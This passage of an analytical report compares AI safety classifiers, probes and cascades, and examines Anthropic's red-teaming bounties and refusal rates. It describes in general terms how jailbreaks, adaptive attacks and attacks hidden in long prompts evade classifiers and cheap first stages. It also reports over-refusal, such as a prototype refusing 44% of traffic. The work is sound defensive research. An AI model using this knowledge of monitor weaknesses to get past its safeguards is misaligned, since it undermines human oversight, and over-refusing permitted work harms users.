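The RealGuard tests make it possible to compare label-only, written and latent classifiers in both units. The table gives average F1 over the three tasks. The operation counts are based on two operations per parameter per token for a 500-token exchange, excluding the instructions in the prompt.

| Classifier | Average F1 | Time per input | Operations |
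|---|---|---|---|
| Label-only, 3B | 82.98% | 50 ms | 3.1 trillion |
| Label-only, 8B | 82.95% | 68 ms | 8.2 trillion |
| GuardReasoner, 1B | 81.67% | 425 ms | 1.6 trillion |
| GuardReasoner, 3B | 82.52% | 622 ms | 4.7 trillion |
| GuardReasoner, 8B | 83.95% | 792 ms | 12.6 trillion |
| RealGuard, 3B | 84.28% | 49 ms | 3.1 trillion |
| RealGuard, 8B | 84.91% | 57 ms | 8.3 trillion |

With a limit of 100 milliseconds, no version of GuardReasoner is fast enough, so a label-only classifier is the better choice. With a limit of 12.6 trillion operations, the alternative to the largest GuardReasoner is a label-only classifier with about 12 billion parameters. Liu, Li and colleagues didn't test one, but the label-only version didn't improve when it went from three to eight billion parameters, so a further increase might not help much either. If so, written reasoning would score about a point higher.

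RealGuard does better than both, whichever unit is used. Its three-billion-parameter version scores slightly higher than the largest GuardReasoner with a quarter of the operations. In these tests, some reasoning was worth the extra compute, but not the compute needed to write it out.

The difference between counting operations and measuring time grows with the length of the exchange. At nearly 20,000 tokens, the average in Anthropic's traffic sample, GuardReasoner's explanation would add less than 2% to the operations but would take at least as long to write as it would for a shorter exchange.

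The 2-millisecond gap in measured time between RealGuard and CoLaGuard is too small to justify preferring either. At eight billion parameters, the label-only classifier does slightly less computation than RealGuard, yet its measured time is 11 milliseconds longer.

Times from different studies vary far more. The eight-billion-parameter GuardReasoner takes 36 milliseconds per query in its developers' tests, 792 in RealGuard's and 4,408 in CoLaGuard's. The lowest figure almost certainly comes from processing many queries together and dividing the total time by the number of queries, because one chip couldn't generate 260 tokens in sequence that fast. In the developers' tests, reasoning made GuardReasoner take about 2.6 times as long as its label-only baseline, close to the 2.7 times that Sreedhar and colleagues found with a similar set-up.

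LR-Guard shows how much grouping queries can change a comparison. It adds 32 trained placeholders after the prompt: 8 for a harmless interpretation, 8 for a harmful one and 16 for weighing the two. The model processes all 32 at once instead of running latent steps one after another. Islam and colleagues compared it with ARBITER, a classifier that writes out the same three stages.

| Queries processed together | ARBITER, time per query | LR-Guard, time per query | Ratio |
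|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9,360 ms | 70 ms | 133 |
| 50 | 558 ms | 25 ms | 23 |

Grouping queries reduces the compute needed for written reasoning but doesn't shorten each user's wait. At 558 milliseconds per query, a group of 50 takes about 28 seconds. Other output also takes time. When LR-Guard listed the phrases that made a prompt unsafe along with its verdict, its time for a single query rose from 70 to 505 milliseconds.

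### Does more reasoning make a classifier harder to fool?

Many researchers expect reasoning to be a better use of the budget. *RSafe* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to train classifiers to reason, in the hope that this will help against attacks and new kinds of harm. Liu, Gao and colleagues inferred that GuardReasoner was more robust from its larger lead on benchmarks with adversarial prompts, citing a lead of 5.36 points on ToxicChat. The runner-up there was GPT-4o prompted to reason step by step, so that lead doesn't measure the benefit of reasoning over not reasoning. On WildGuardTest, which also contains adversarial prompts, GuardReasoner beat WildGuard, a classifier that doesn't reason, by 0.27 points.

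The detailed results from Sreedhar and colleagues are more useful because they cover different reasoning lengths. The table shows F1 scores on three tests with adversarial material.

| Test and model | No reasoning | One sentence | Full reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuardMix prompts, Llama | 88.5% | 88.6% | 88.2% |
| WildGuardMix prompts, Gemma | 88.3% | 88.3% | 87.0% |
| JailbreakBench answers, Llama | 86.1% | 87.4% | 85.0% |
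| JailbreakBench answers, Gemma | 82.7% | 85.9% | 87.1% |
| Prompt injection, Llama | 92.0% | 90.9% | 89.0% |
| Prompt injection, Gemma | 82.6% | Not reported | 91.6% |

Full reasoning ranked last for Llama on all three tests but helped Gemma considerably on two. Longer reasoning therefore doesn't reliably make a classifier harder to fool, and its effect may depend on how well the model did without it.

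Replacing written reasoning with latent steps may reduce robustness. Liu, Li and colleagues ran a separate test on 3,095 adversarial examples, mostly from the WildJailbreak collection. GuardReasoner beat RealGuard by 2.8 points at one billion parameters and 1.0 at eight billion, and was almost level with it at three billion. CoLaGuard scored 88.2%, compared with 93.6% for GuardReasoner at the same size. But on WildJailbreak, LR-Guard caught more harmful prompts than ARBITER, 96.7% compared with 96.2%. None of these tests included a matching label-only classifier, so they don't measure how much either kind of reasoning helped.

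They also all used fixed sets of prompts. Sai and colleagues leave attackers who adapt to the classifier for future work.

Written reasoning also makes it harder to choose a threshold. As described earlier, Chegini and colleagues found that reasoning raised accuracy but greatly reduced the share of harmful texts caught at a 1% false-positive rate. A likely reason is that the verdict becomes almost certain once the classifier has written its conclusion. After writing that a request seeks help with a weapon, it will almost always answer "unsafe", even if the explanation is mistaken.

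Suppose this happens with 200 of 10,000 harmless conversations, and all 200 score very close to 1. An operator who can accept only ten false alarms has to set the threshold above nearly all of those scores, and most real attacks will score below it too. A classifier that answers directly can give doubtful cases a middling score, which leaves room for a threshold between them and the clear attacks.

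The three studies of latent reasoning report F1 and error rates at default settings, so it isn't clear whether latent steps push scores to the extremes in the same way. LR-Guard wrongly flagged 9% of the harmless prompts in WildJailbreak, far more than a live service could accept. CoLaGuard would be convenient for testing this, because the same trained model can run with zero to six latent steps. An experimenter could set a 0.1% false-positive rate for each number of steps and see whether the extra steps still catch more attacks.

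## Can probes and cascades change the ranking?

Probes and cascades can change the ranking if only one side of the comparison uses them. Two trained classifiers of the same size take the same compute to run, whether their examples came from a constitution or from human annotators, because neither receives the rules as input. Architecture has a much larger effect. In one test at Anthropic, putting a linear probe in front of a standalone classifier cut compute by a factor of 100 and increased the number of attacks caught. But nearly all the classifiers in Anthropic's tests learned from the same constitutional data, so the results show the effect of architecture, not whether the constitution helped.

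### Reusing the guarded model's work

A standalone classifier has to process an exchange from the beginning, although the guarded model has already done so. For each token, every layer of the guarded model produces a list of numbers, its activations. A linear probe multiplies each of these numbers by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the sum to a probability:

p = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the list of activations, w the weights and b a constant. The function σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. The sum before this conversion is the logit, which is positive when the probe rates the input as more likely harmful than not.

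A prompt has many tokens, so the developer also has to choose how to get a single score from them. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues tried three ways in their 2025 study:

- A mean probe averages the activations over the whole prompt.
- An exponential moving average (EMA) probe scores each token and keeps a running average in which the newest score counts for half. The final score is the highest value that this average reaches.
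- A suffix probe adds a question to the end of the prompt, asking whether the text contains information that enables biological harm, and uses only the activations at the last token.

The choice between a plain average and a moving average matters most for long prompts. Suppose 10 consecutive tokens in a 1,000-token prompt score 0.9 and the rest score 0. The plain average is 0.009, but the moving average peaks at about 0.9.

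Retraining a copy of the last layer is a less extreme way to reuse the guarded model's computation. The developer trains the copy to classify, using the activations from the layer below as input. The guarded model doesn't change, so its answers can't get worse. The extra compute is that of one layer, plus whatever the model needs to process the added question.

### One layer against a model a quarter of the size

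Cunningham, Peng and colleagues compared these methods with four standalone classifiers, which needed 0.6%, 2%, 9% and 25% of the guarded model's compute. They trained all of them on the same set of about 70,000 prompts, which Claude 3.5 models generated from a constitution. Half the prompts were requests for information about biological weapons and half were harmless. The table shows which standalone classifiers each method scored close to on log-space AUROC, the average detection rate at low false-positive rates.

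| Method | Compute, as a share of the guarded model's | Closest standalone classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Mean probe | 0.1% (illustrative) | Weaker than the 0.6% one |
| EMA probe | 0.1% (illustrative) | Between the 2% and 9% ones |
| Suffix probe | 3% | Between the 2% and 9% ones |
| One retrained layer | 4.25% (illustrative) | About equal to the 25% one |

By these figures, the retrained layer needed about a sixth of the compute of the standalone classifier it matched. Retraining 2, 4, 8 or 16 layers brought no clear improvement. Anthropic keeps the model's architecture confidential, so the compute figures marked as illustrative are assumptions. The ratios could be well off, but one layer of a large model must take far less compute than a separate model a quarter of its size.

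The standalone classifiers may also have been weaker than they needed to be. Their developers had pretrained each on an amount of data proportional to its size, and Cunningham, Peng and colleagues acknowledge that longer training or distillation could shift the comparison in favour of small models. The standalone classifiers and the retrained layer also had the added question in their input, along with a warning about code words, but the mean and EMA probes did not.

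All of these classifiers judged only prompts and, as mentioned earlier, no attacker had targeted any of them.

### The compute a cascade needs

In a cascade, every exchange goes through the first stage and some go on to the second. The average cost is

cost per exchange = C₁ + f × C₂

where C₁ and C₂ are the costs of the two stages and f is the share of exchanges that the first stage escalates. Harmful exchanges are so rare that f is close to the share of harmless traffic that looks suspicious to the first stage.

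In the first cascade that Cunningham and colleagues built in their 2026 study, the first stage used about a third as much compute as the second and escalated about 10% of traffic. If the second stage's compute, C₂, is 1, the total is 0.333 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.433. The first stage accounts for 0.333 / 0.433, or 77%, of that total, which matches the share they report.

The formula also implies that the second stage alone would have needed 2.3 times as much compute as this cascade. The factor calculated earlier from the published savings is only about 1.8, so at least one of the figures must be quite approximate.

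Better thresholds couldn't have reduced this cascade's compute much, because the first stage alone uses a third as much as the second. With a probe as the first stage, C₁ is almost zero. When Cunningham and colleagues made this change, the probe escalated about 5.5% of live traffic, so the cascade used about 0.055 times the second stage's compute. That is a 7.9-fold reduction from 0.433, and they report a reduction of roughly eightfold.

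The best first stage depends on the compute budget. In the 2025 study, the second stage was the full-size model, trained as a classifier. With a budget of 5% of that model's compute, the EMA probe could escalate 4.9% of harmless prompts, but the retrained layer could escalate only 0.75% because running it used most of the budget. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues found that the probe did better at budgets below 5% and the layer generally did better at larger ones. Either cascade used less than a tenth of the full-size classifier's compute and lost little accuracy.

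At some settings, the cascade was slightly more accurate than the full-size classifier alone. The two stages made different mistakes, so the first stage cleared harmless prompts that the second would have flagged. This is a gain against a fixed set of attacks, but a live attacker could look for prompts that the weaker first stage never escalates.

### Training a probe to follow an answer

The probes in the 2026 study classify whole exchanges. Like Anthropic's earlier output classifier, they must score every token, although each training example has only one label. A harmful answer may begin with several harmless sentences. If training pushes the probe to score those sentences as harmful, the probe will also raise false alarms on harmless answers that begin the same way.

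Cunningham and colleagues changed the training in two ways. The first, logit smoothing, replaces each token's logit with the average over the last M tokens:

z̄_t = (z_t + z_(t−1) + … + z_(t−M+1)) / M

The probe averages logits over a window of 16 tokens. If 15 tokens have a logit of −3 and one has a spurious logit of 10, the average is about −2.2, so the spike alone doesn't cause a block. In use, an exponential moving average replaces the window, which needs only one stored number.

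The second change, a softmax-weighted loss, gives more weight to the tokens at which the probe is most confident of harm:

L = Σ w_t × BCE(y, σ(z̄_t)), with w_t = exp(z̄_t / c) / Σ exp(z̄_u / c)

BCE is the binary cross-entropy described earlier, y is the label of the exchange, and the sum in the denominator covers every scored position u. The constant c, which was 1 in these experiments, controls how sharply the weights favour high scores.

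Suppose an answer has three scored positions with smoothed logits of −4, −4 and 2.

| True label | Loss with equal weights | Softmax-weighted loss |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 2.72 | 0.15 |
| Harmless | 0.72 | 2.12 |

If the answer is harmful, the probe has done well, since it gave the opening a low score and flagged the end. Equal weights would still penalise it heavily for the low score on the opening. If the answer is harmless, flagging the end is a serious mistake because it would have cut the user off, and the weighted loss is about three times the equal-weight loss.

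Each change lowered the attack success rate, and the two together lowered it most. The combination also did better than the cumulative-maximum loss that Sharma and colleagues used for their output classifier. About 1.4% of attacks succeeded against a probe that used activations from every layer, and probes that used fewer layers did consistently worse.

These results make it harder to interpret any comparison that describes a classifier only as "a probe", because two probes could have the same training data and use nearly the same compute to run but differ considerably in robustness because of their loss functions.

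### A hundredfold saving on recorded attacks

Cunningham and colleagues tested the probe on about 7,000 recorded red-team exchanges against two standalone constitutional classifiers. One was a fine-tuned Claude Haiku 4.5, and the other was an internal model about a third of its size. When all three were set to flag 0.1% of WildChat, the probe missed fewer attacks than the smaller classifier and almost as few as the larger one.

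They then combined pairs of classifiers by averaging their logits:

z = α × z₁ + (1 − α) × z₂

Combining the probe with the Haiku classifier worked substantially better than using either alone. The combination also beat the pair of standalone classifiers, which needs more compute. The probe's scores correlated less with the Haiku classifier's than the smaller standalone classifier's did, so the probe was more likely than the smaller classifier to catch what the Haiku classifier missed.

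However, the researchers chose α for each pair by minimising the attack success rate on the test set, which tends to make a combination look better than it would on new attacks. The problem is probably small for the probe and the Haiku classifier, because equal weights, which require no tuning, worked nearly as well.

The largest saving came from a cascade of the same two classifiers. The probe scored every exchange and passed only those above a threshold to the Haiku classifier. For those exchanges, the system averaged the two classifiers' logits. The cascade was more robust than the Haiku classifier alone and used a hundredth of the compute. The cascade formula implies that at most about 1% of exchanges reached the second stage.

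The factor of 100 is best taken as what was possible on recorded attacks. In live use, at 5.5% escalation, the saving compared with running the second stage on everything would be about 18-fold. (The next section covers how that system fared against red teamers.)

Other tasks may allow much smaller savings. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes and standalone models on the same synthetic data to recognise conversations that could lead to serious harm, such as requests for medical advice. One standalone model with eight billion parameters did as well judging only the 40% of cases in which the probe was least certain as it did judging all of them, a 2.5-fold saving.

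The same study shows why the choice of metric matters. On AUROC, the probes were comparable to medium-sized language models that needed about a million times as much compute. But at a 1% false-positive rate, the best probe caught 43% of the high-stakes cases, while the best language model caught 55%.

### What a cheap first stage can miss

A cascade can't catch an attack that its first stage doesn't escalate. If the first stage escalates 80% of attacks and the second catches 95% of those, the system catches 76%, and a perfect second stage would raise this only to 80%.

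Majhi, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?*, found a severe case of confident error in a cascade of conventional jailbreak classifiers. The low-compute first stage judged prompts by how often certain words and character sequences occurred. It confidently labelled as harmless 72% of the attacks in collections it hadn't trained on. Because the cascade escalated only uncertain cases, those attacks never reached the stronger model. Probes use much richer information than word counts, but they can also be confidently wrong.

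*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) describes a probe that blocked 89 of 100 plain harmful prompts but none of 300 prompts from an attack that adapted to the defences. Even the highest-scoring of the 300 fell well below the threshold. A test on the plain prompts alone would have made the probe look strong. This was a different probe from Anthropic's, so the result is only weak evidence of how Anthropic's would have done.

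Long inputs are another weakness. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind tested probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They trained most of the probes only on short prompts, then tested them on attacks hidden in prompts containing entire codebases. The probe they selected uses learned weights to average token scores within a sliding window of ten tokens, and takes the highest average. They compared it with a mean probe, an EMA probe and Gemini 2.5 Flash, a general model given a detection prompt.

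| Classifier | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Known jailbreaks missed | Automated red-team prompts missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean probe | 99.1% | 0.5% | 70.5% | 47.6% |
| EMA probe | 1.7% | 13.6% | 3.0% | 14.2% |
| Selected probe | 3.0% | 1.2% | 2.4% | 42.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.1% | 0.7% | 8.7% | 20.7% |

The mean probe missed nearly every long attack. The EMA probe caught almost all of them, but it flagged more than one in eight harmless long prompts, which would be far too many if each flag meant a refusal. The selected probe handled long prompts well but missed twice as many automated red-team prompts as Gemini did. Kramár and colleagues say their techniques don't significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt.

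False alarms matter less in a first stage because they trigger a second check rather than a refusal, but they do increase compute. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports that probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sounded harmful, and that a threshold chosen on one dataset didn't carry over to another. If a change in traffic or an update to the guarded model raised the escalation rate from 5% to 10%, a cascade with a probe as its first stage would need twice the compute.

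### Conventional classifiers get the same discount

Probes and cascades don't require a constitution. Kramár and colleagues used short attack prompts that cyber-security experts had curated and labelled, and their cascade had a lower error than Gemini 2.5 Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. The error bars overlapped, so the improvement in accuracy is uncertain. Their error measure weighted a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack.

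A small probe trained on conventional labels can also come close to a full-size classifier. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) describes a 12.6-million-parameter probe that scored an F1 of 82.7% on BeaverTails, compared with 84.4% for the seven-billion-parameter WildGuard. The probe reads the activations of an eight-billion-parameter model, so it adds little compute only if the operator is already running that model. A company that uses the guarded model through someone else's service usually can't see its activations and has to use a standalone classifier.

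*Beyond Linear Probes* (Oldfield, Torr and colleagues, 2025) builds a cascade inside a single probe. The probe starts with a weighted sum of activations and, if the result is uncertain, adds terms that multiply activations together. On WildGuardMix, which has ordinary harmful or harmless labels, using all the terms raised F1 from 88.0% to 88.9% with activations from Gemma 3 27B. Adding the terms only for uncertain prompts often did as well as using them every time, and took little more computation than a linear probe. A neural-network probe with the same number of parameters scored 88.5%, so the choice of design made little difference at matched size.

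Standalone classifiers can benefit in the same way. *SafeRoute* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) paired the one-billion and eight-billion-parameter versions of Llama Guard 3. On WildGuardMix, the small version had an F1 of 0.670 and the large one 0.705. An ideal router, which used the large version only when it was right and the small one was wrong, would have reached 0.810 while sending 5.09% of the items to the large version. Estimated from model size, the pair would need about 18% of the compute used to run the large version on every item.

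A real router has to predict which items need the large model without access to the right answers. Lee and colleagues trained a small network to do this. Its F1 on WildGuardMix was 0.54, well short of a perfect score of 1 but clearly better than the 0.29 scored by a rule that escalated whenever the small model was uncertain.

Any design can use a cascade, and a comparison that gives one to only some designs can reverse their ranking. The table shows operations per exchange for the two eight-billion-parameter classifiers from the earlier example. Both judge a 500-token exchange, but only one also reads a 2,000-token policy. The figures assume no caching and cover each classifier running alone and behind a probe that escalates 5% of traffic.

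| Classifier | Alone | Behind a probe |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 8 trillion | 0.4 trillion |
| Policy-conditioned | 40 trillion | 2 trillion |

If only the policy-conditioned classifier were behind a probe, it would need a quarter of the fixed classifier's compute. With a probe in front of both, it needs five times the fixed classifier's compute, the same ratio as with no probes.

A cascade can still make the design that uses more compute a better choice. An operator that escalates 5% of exchanges and can average 8 trillion operations per exchange could use up to 160 trillion on each escalated one, which is enough for a long policy and a good deal of written reasoning. Only the escalated exchanges would have to wait. OpenAI takes this approach, using small classifiers to choose what Safety Reasoner evaluates.

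The probe in a cascade is a fixed classifier. If the operator adds a new rule, the probe may score content that breaks it as harmless, and that content would never reach the model that has the new policy in its prompt. The operator would have to retrain the probe, or escalate much more traffic until new training examples were ready. A test of how well a cascade follows changed rules should therefore include the probe.

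The source of the training data could also change how much compute a cascade uses, by changing its escalation rate. Suppose two probes each escalate 95% of attacks, but the one trained on a constitution's harmless topics escalates 3% of ordinary traffic and the one trained on conventional labels escalates 6%. The first cascade would need half the compute, even though the two have the same architecture. Testing this would require a standalone classifier and a cascade trained on constitutional data, and the same pair trained on conventional labels. Anthropic's studies cover only the constitutional pair.

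## What do human red teaming and live traffic show?

Skilled attackers have typically needed tens of hours to find a serious weakness in Anthropic's classifiers, and the latest system in the company's published comparison refuses about one query in 2,000. These are good results for a product, but they can't show whether a conventional classifier would have done worse, because Anthropic trained every classifier in these tests from a constitution. Even the ranking among Anthropic's systems depends on very few vulnerabilities, with 13 found in the oldest and 1 in the newest.

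### A prototype that refused 44% of traffic

Sharma and colleagues ran the first large test as a two-month bug bounty on HackerOne, a platform that connects companies with security testers. They invited 405 of 800 applicants, and about 183 were active, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and the classifiers blocked them at least three times. Participants tried to find a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that would get detailed answers to all ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

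The headline figure for the red teaming effort is over 3,000 hours. The central estimate is 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417. Sharma and colleagues calibrated the estimate with participants' self-reported hours, which they say may make it too high.

None of the 113 reports answered all ten questions, even at half the detail of an unguarded model. Nine reports answered more than six at that standard. When full detail was required, no report answered more than five, and the most successful participant reached six by combining several reports.

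One report seemed to succeed completely, but only because a software error let participants receive up to 128 tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer. The error wasn't in the classifier, but a real attacker would have benefited from it just as much.

The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai. A usable threshold would have let more attacks through, and nobody ran the bounty at one. The result therefore doesn't show how robust the classifiers would be at a refusal rate of 0.1%. The classifiers were also fine-tuned versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model they guarded, so screening an exchange took roughly as much compute as answering it.

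Sharma and colleagues later replayed a sample of the bounty's prompts. Adding the input classifier reduced the success rate from 14% to 2%, and adding both classifiers reduced it to 0.5%. Their improved method did better still with the same rules and refused about 1.74% of traffic, but no attacker had targeted it.

### The public challenge

In February 2025, Anthropic opened a different version to the public for a week, with eight questions about chemical weapons. Of the 13,960 people who tried it, 339 got past the first question. They spent about 3,700 hours on it and had more than 300,000 chats.

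No entrant answered all eight questions in the first five days, but four did in the last two. Anthropic judged that one of them had found a universal jailbreak, another had come close, and the other two had used methods that didn't meet its definition. It paid the four a total of $55,000.

According to Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), each of the four needed at least 33 hours, and the average was 50. Even after seven answers, the eighth took at least three more hours. The successful attacks produced less detailed answers than an unguarded model. The average scores of passing answers on the eight questions add up to 38.7 rubric points, compared with 56.0 for the unguarded model. Anthropic calls the unguarded scores "consistently much higher", but on the second question the jailbreaks scored higher, 4.8 against 4.4. Attackers also had little reason to improve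 an answer once it had passed, so the gap may overstate how much quality they had to give up.

The challenge was easier than a real attack in two ways. Participants could use an automated grader to check whether each answer was detailed enough, which someone without expertise would struggle to judge. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas in normal operation it can generate variations on a reported jailbreak and retrain on them. When it tried this on about 16,000 prompts from the earlier bounty, training on variations of the first half cut the success rate on the second half from 11% to 0.53%. The retraining also raised the false alarm rate on a set of graduate-level biology questions from 17.9% to 21.5%.

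The bounty produced no universal jailbreak and the public challenge produced one, but the challenge also drew more people, gave them faster feedback and had two fewer questions, so the difference doesn't show that the second classifier was weaker. The 50 hours also don't apply directly to the classifiers Anthropic later deployed, which are smaller and have a lower target for false positives. Anthropic acknowledges that they might be less robust.

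### Four systems compared

Cunningham and colleagues put four generations of classifier through human red teaming and measured their refusals on production traffic. Because some systems received much more testing than others, their main measure is a rate:

vulnerability discovery rate = 1,000 × high-risk vulnerabilities / red-teaming queries

A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that gets the model to answer more than five of eight target questions, with each answer scoring at least half as high on the rubric as the unguarded model's. Compute in the table is relative to the previous-generation system, which had separate input and output classifiers.

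| System | Relative compute | Production refusals | High-risk vulnerabilities | Queries | Discovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | 100 | 0.073% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.0187 |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.0089 |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.0088 |
| Production system, with a probe first | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.0051 |

The savings in compute are far too large to be due to chance. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* also reports that the production system's overhead is roughly 1%, but this is a percentage of the compute used by the guarded model, Claude Opus 4.

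The 0.050% refusal rate comes from a shadow deployment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic from December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026. In a shadow deployment, a system scores real traffic without acting on the scores. Cunningham and colleagues say the rates in their comparison are from the first week after deployment, so the measurement period may differ between systems.

Anthropic's summary describes the 0.05% as refusals of harmless queries, while the paper defines it as the share of all queries refused. The difference could matter at rates this low. If one query in 10,000 were harmful and the system caught all of them, a fifth of its refusals would be correct.

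### How much of the ranking could be chance?

Suppose the exchange classifier and the last-generation system were equally easy to break. Testers found 15 high-risk vulnerabilities in the two systems combined, and 226,000 of the 921,000 queries went to the exchange classifier. Each vulnerability would then have had a 24.5% chance of turning up there. The probability that two or fewer of the 15 did so is

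P(X ≤ 2) = Σ C(15, k) × 0.245ᵏ × 0.755¹⁵⁻ᵏ, for k from 0 to 2

where C(15, k) is the number of ways to choose k vulnerabilities from 15. The three terms are 0.015, 0.071 and 0.163, which add up to about 0.25. A gap this large in the exchange classifier's favour would therefore arise by chance about a quarter of the time, even if the systems were equally robust. The next table applies the same test to the other systems and gives an exact 95% interval for each rate, now per million queries.

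| System | Rate per million | 95% interval | One-sided p against last generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | 18.7 | 10.0 to 32.0 | |
| Exchange classifier | 8.8 | 1.1 to 32.0 | 0.25 |
| Two-stage cascade | 8.8 | 2.9 to 20.5 | 0.11 |
| Production system | 5.1 | 0.1 to 28.1 | 0.15 |

None of the newer systems is significantly better than the last generation at the 5% level. The production system had so little testing that even finding no vulnerabilities would have given a p-value of 0.04. With twice as many queries and two vulnerabilities, the p-value would have been about 0.05. The data are compatible with the production system being anywhere from far more robust than the last generation to 1.8 times as vulnerable.

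Pooling the three newer systems gives 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, with a p-value of 0.045 against the previous generation. This is weak evidence that the newer systems are better as a group, because the decision to pool them came after the results were known.

These calculations treat every query as independent, but one attacker may send thousands of queries while refining a single idea, then submit several versions of it. If the last generation's 13 vulnerabilities were variations on six weaknesses, its rate would be 8.6 per million, almost the same as the exchange classifier's.

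The number of queries is also an awkward measure of effort. A tester who writes a script to send 10,000 poor prompts lowers the discovery rate without making the system safer. Cunningham and colleagues counted queries only from users who had more than 5% of their queries refused, to exclude people using the programme for other purposes. Whether a user passes that filter depends partly on the classifier, so the same behaviour could count as red teaming on one system and not on another.

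Discovery times don't establish the ranking either. The production system's one vulnerability took 30 hours to find, and Cunningham and colleagues point out that no other system had a longer minimum. But a system with one vulnerability will tend to have a longer minimum than a system with 13, because each extra vulnerability is another chance of a quick find. The two-stage cascade's average discovery time was 33 hours, slightly longer than the production system's 30.

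The results for universal jailbreaks are similarly sparse. Four attacks got the last-generation system to answer all eight questions, after an average of 27 hours by the attackers' own account. One attack did this against the exchange classifier and took 100 hours. None did this against the cascade or the production system during the bounty. However, experts working outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks for the cascade, with considerable effort and automated tools, so a bounty that finds none doesn't show that none exist.

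### What else changed between the tests

The four systems differed in more than their design.

| | Last generation | Exchange classifier | Two-stage cascade | Production system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guarded model | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Claude Opus 4 | Claude Opus 4 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| Base of the classifiers | Claude Haiku 3.5 and a smaller model | Claude Haiku 3.5 | Claude Haiku 4.5 and a smaller model | Claude Haiku 4.5, plus a probe |
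| Questions | Original eight | Original eight | Four replaced | Four replaced |
| Practice questions and rubrics | No | No | Yes | Yes |

Some of these changes should have made the later systems look weaker. For the last two systems, Cunningham and colleagues raised the top reward to $35,000, added a bonus for especially detailed answers and let attackers practise on the old questions. Testers had probably gained experience too. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025) reports that participants in a bounty ending in May 2025 would move to a new one on Claude Opus 4.

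Other changes could have made the later systems look stronger. Testers no longer used up credits when they sent queries, so they may have sent more for each vulnerability they found. Attacks that worked on fewer questions earned smaller rewards than before, so some testers may not have developed or reported them. Replacing half the questions could have raised or lowered the rate, because the questions vary so much in difficulty.

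Cunningham and colleagues don't think the change from Sonnet 3.7 to Opus 4 had much effect, because earlier work had found that robustness depends mainly on the classifier. The guarded model may still matter for attacks that disguise the text, since the disguise also makes it harder for the model to answer well. On a set of difficult science questions, one such attack reduced Opus 4's accuracy from 74.2% to 49%, and another reduced it to 32.3%. A more capable model might lose less accuracy and still give an answer detailed enough for the attack to count as successful.

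The systems differ in too many ways for the ranking to isolate the effect of any one change. The ranking also has no conventional control, since all four systems learned from a constitution.

Adding a control would take a lot of testing. Suppose a constitutional classifier has 10 high-risk vulnerabilities per million queries and a conventional one has 20. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the 5% significance level, testers would need about 2.3 million queries on each classifier, enough to find about 70 vulnerabilities in all. Anthropic's four campaigns together produced 21 vulnerabilities from 1.7 million queries.

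### Why 0.38% and 0.073% are both right

Sharma and colleagues reported in 2025 that their classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points. A year later, Cunningham and colleagues reported a refusal rate of 0.073% for a "last-generation" system. Both papers use the name Constitutional Classifiers, but the systems and their thresholds differ.

| System | Restricted subject | Guarded model | Refusals on real traffic |
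|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 bounty prototype | All four weapon types | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | About 44% |
| 2025 improved method, bounty's rules | All four weapon types | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | About 1.74% |
| 2025 improved method, new rules | Chemical weapons | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.38 points added |
| 2026 paper's last-generation system | All four weapon types | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 0.073% |

The 2025 figure measures an increase over the unguarded model, while the 2026 figure is the share of all production traffic refused. The 2026 system also had stricter limits on false positives, as described earlier, and a smaller output classifier.

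Anthropic says the 0.38-point increase wasn't statistically significant, although the interval given earlier for the 19 extra refusals excludes zero. The results probably differ because Anthropic compared two overall refusal rates, each with its own margin of error, while the earlier interval covers only the extra refusals.

Anthropic describes the production system's 0.05% as an 87% drop from the original 0.38%. It is also 32% lower than the figure for the last-generation system in the same paper, and 39% higher than the figure for the two-stage cascade. The 32% drop is a better guide to what the new design achieved, because the production and last-generation systems were measured in more similar ways.

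### Refusals follow the rules

Refusal rates from 2026 vary even more because Anthropic has used classifiers to block much broader subjects. It launched Claude Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked. When the classifier flags a query, a less capable model answers instead, which Anthropic calls a fallback.

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how the company then rewrote the constitution to permit more harmless uses and retrained the classifier. In its tests, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85%. The constitutional method let developers correct a whole class of refusals by starting with the written rules, but the work took several weeks and included consultation with experts. Relabelling data for a conventional classifier might have achieved the same reduction.

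Most of the fall came from a decision to permit more, so it doesn't mean the classifier became 85% better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. Anthropic says it checked that the new version still generally triggers on harmful research and on dual-use research (work that could help either a drug developer or a weapon maker). To show that robustness held up, it would also need to report the share of attacks caught before and after the change.

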